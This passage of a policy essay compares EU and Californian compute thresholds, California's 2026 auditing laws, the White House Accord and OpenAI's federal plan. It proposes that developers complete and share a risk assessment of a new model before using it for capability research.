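The European law is the strictest at release. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can restrict such a model's sale or have it withdrawn. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5, one of the strongest models of 2025, took fewer operations than that to train, so a rule that relies only on training compute can miss a capable model.

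OpenAI's June plan called for a federal framework similar to Illinois's SB 315. In September 2026 California added two laws on auditing. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) explains that SB 813 creates a way to approve independent assessors but does not require developers to hire them. AB 1405 sets up a register of auditors, who must meet independence standards, but audits covered by the law do not need a registered auditor until 2029. Both laws could provide the inspectors that a waiting period or a compute cap would need.

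The White House Accord relies on six companies to keep their promises, and Gan points out that it sets no penalties. Its audits could still reveal poor security or a missing safeguard, and Amodei credits it with encouraging embedded evaluators. But a company that passed every audit could still use a new model to help develop its successor the same day.

California comes closest to covering that step, because large developers must assess catastrophic risks from their own use of models and regularly send the state a summary. But they can start using a model before the state has read anything. This duty might disappear if Congress adopted OpenAI's June plan, which would override state laws on the same frontier risks. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

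Lawmakers could build on the Californian duty without first settling the dispute over thresholds. They could require a developer to finish assessing a new model, and show the assessment to an outside evaluator, before using the model for any capability research. The rule would need to set a minimum wait, so that companies could not rush the assessment, and to cover late checkpoints as well as finished models. It would slow research less than a strict compute cap, but it would apply while a developer can still keep a faulty model from shaping the next one.
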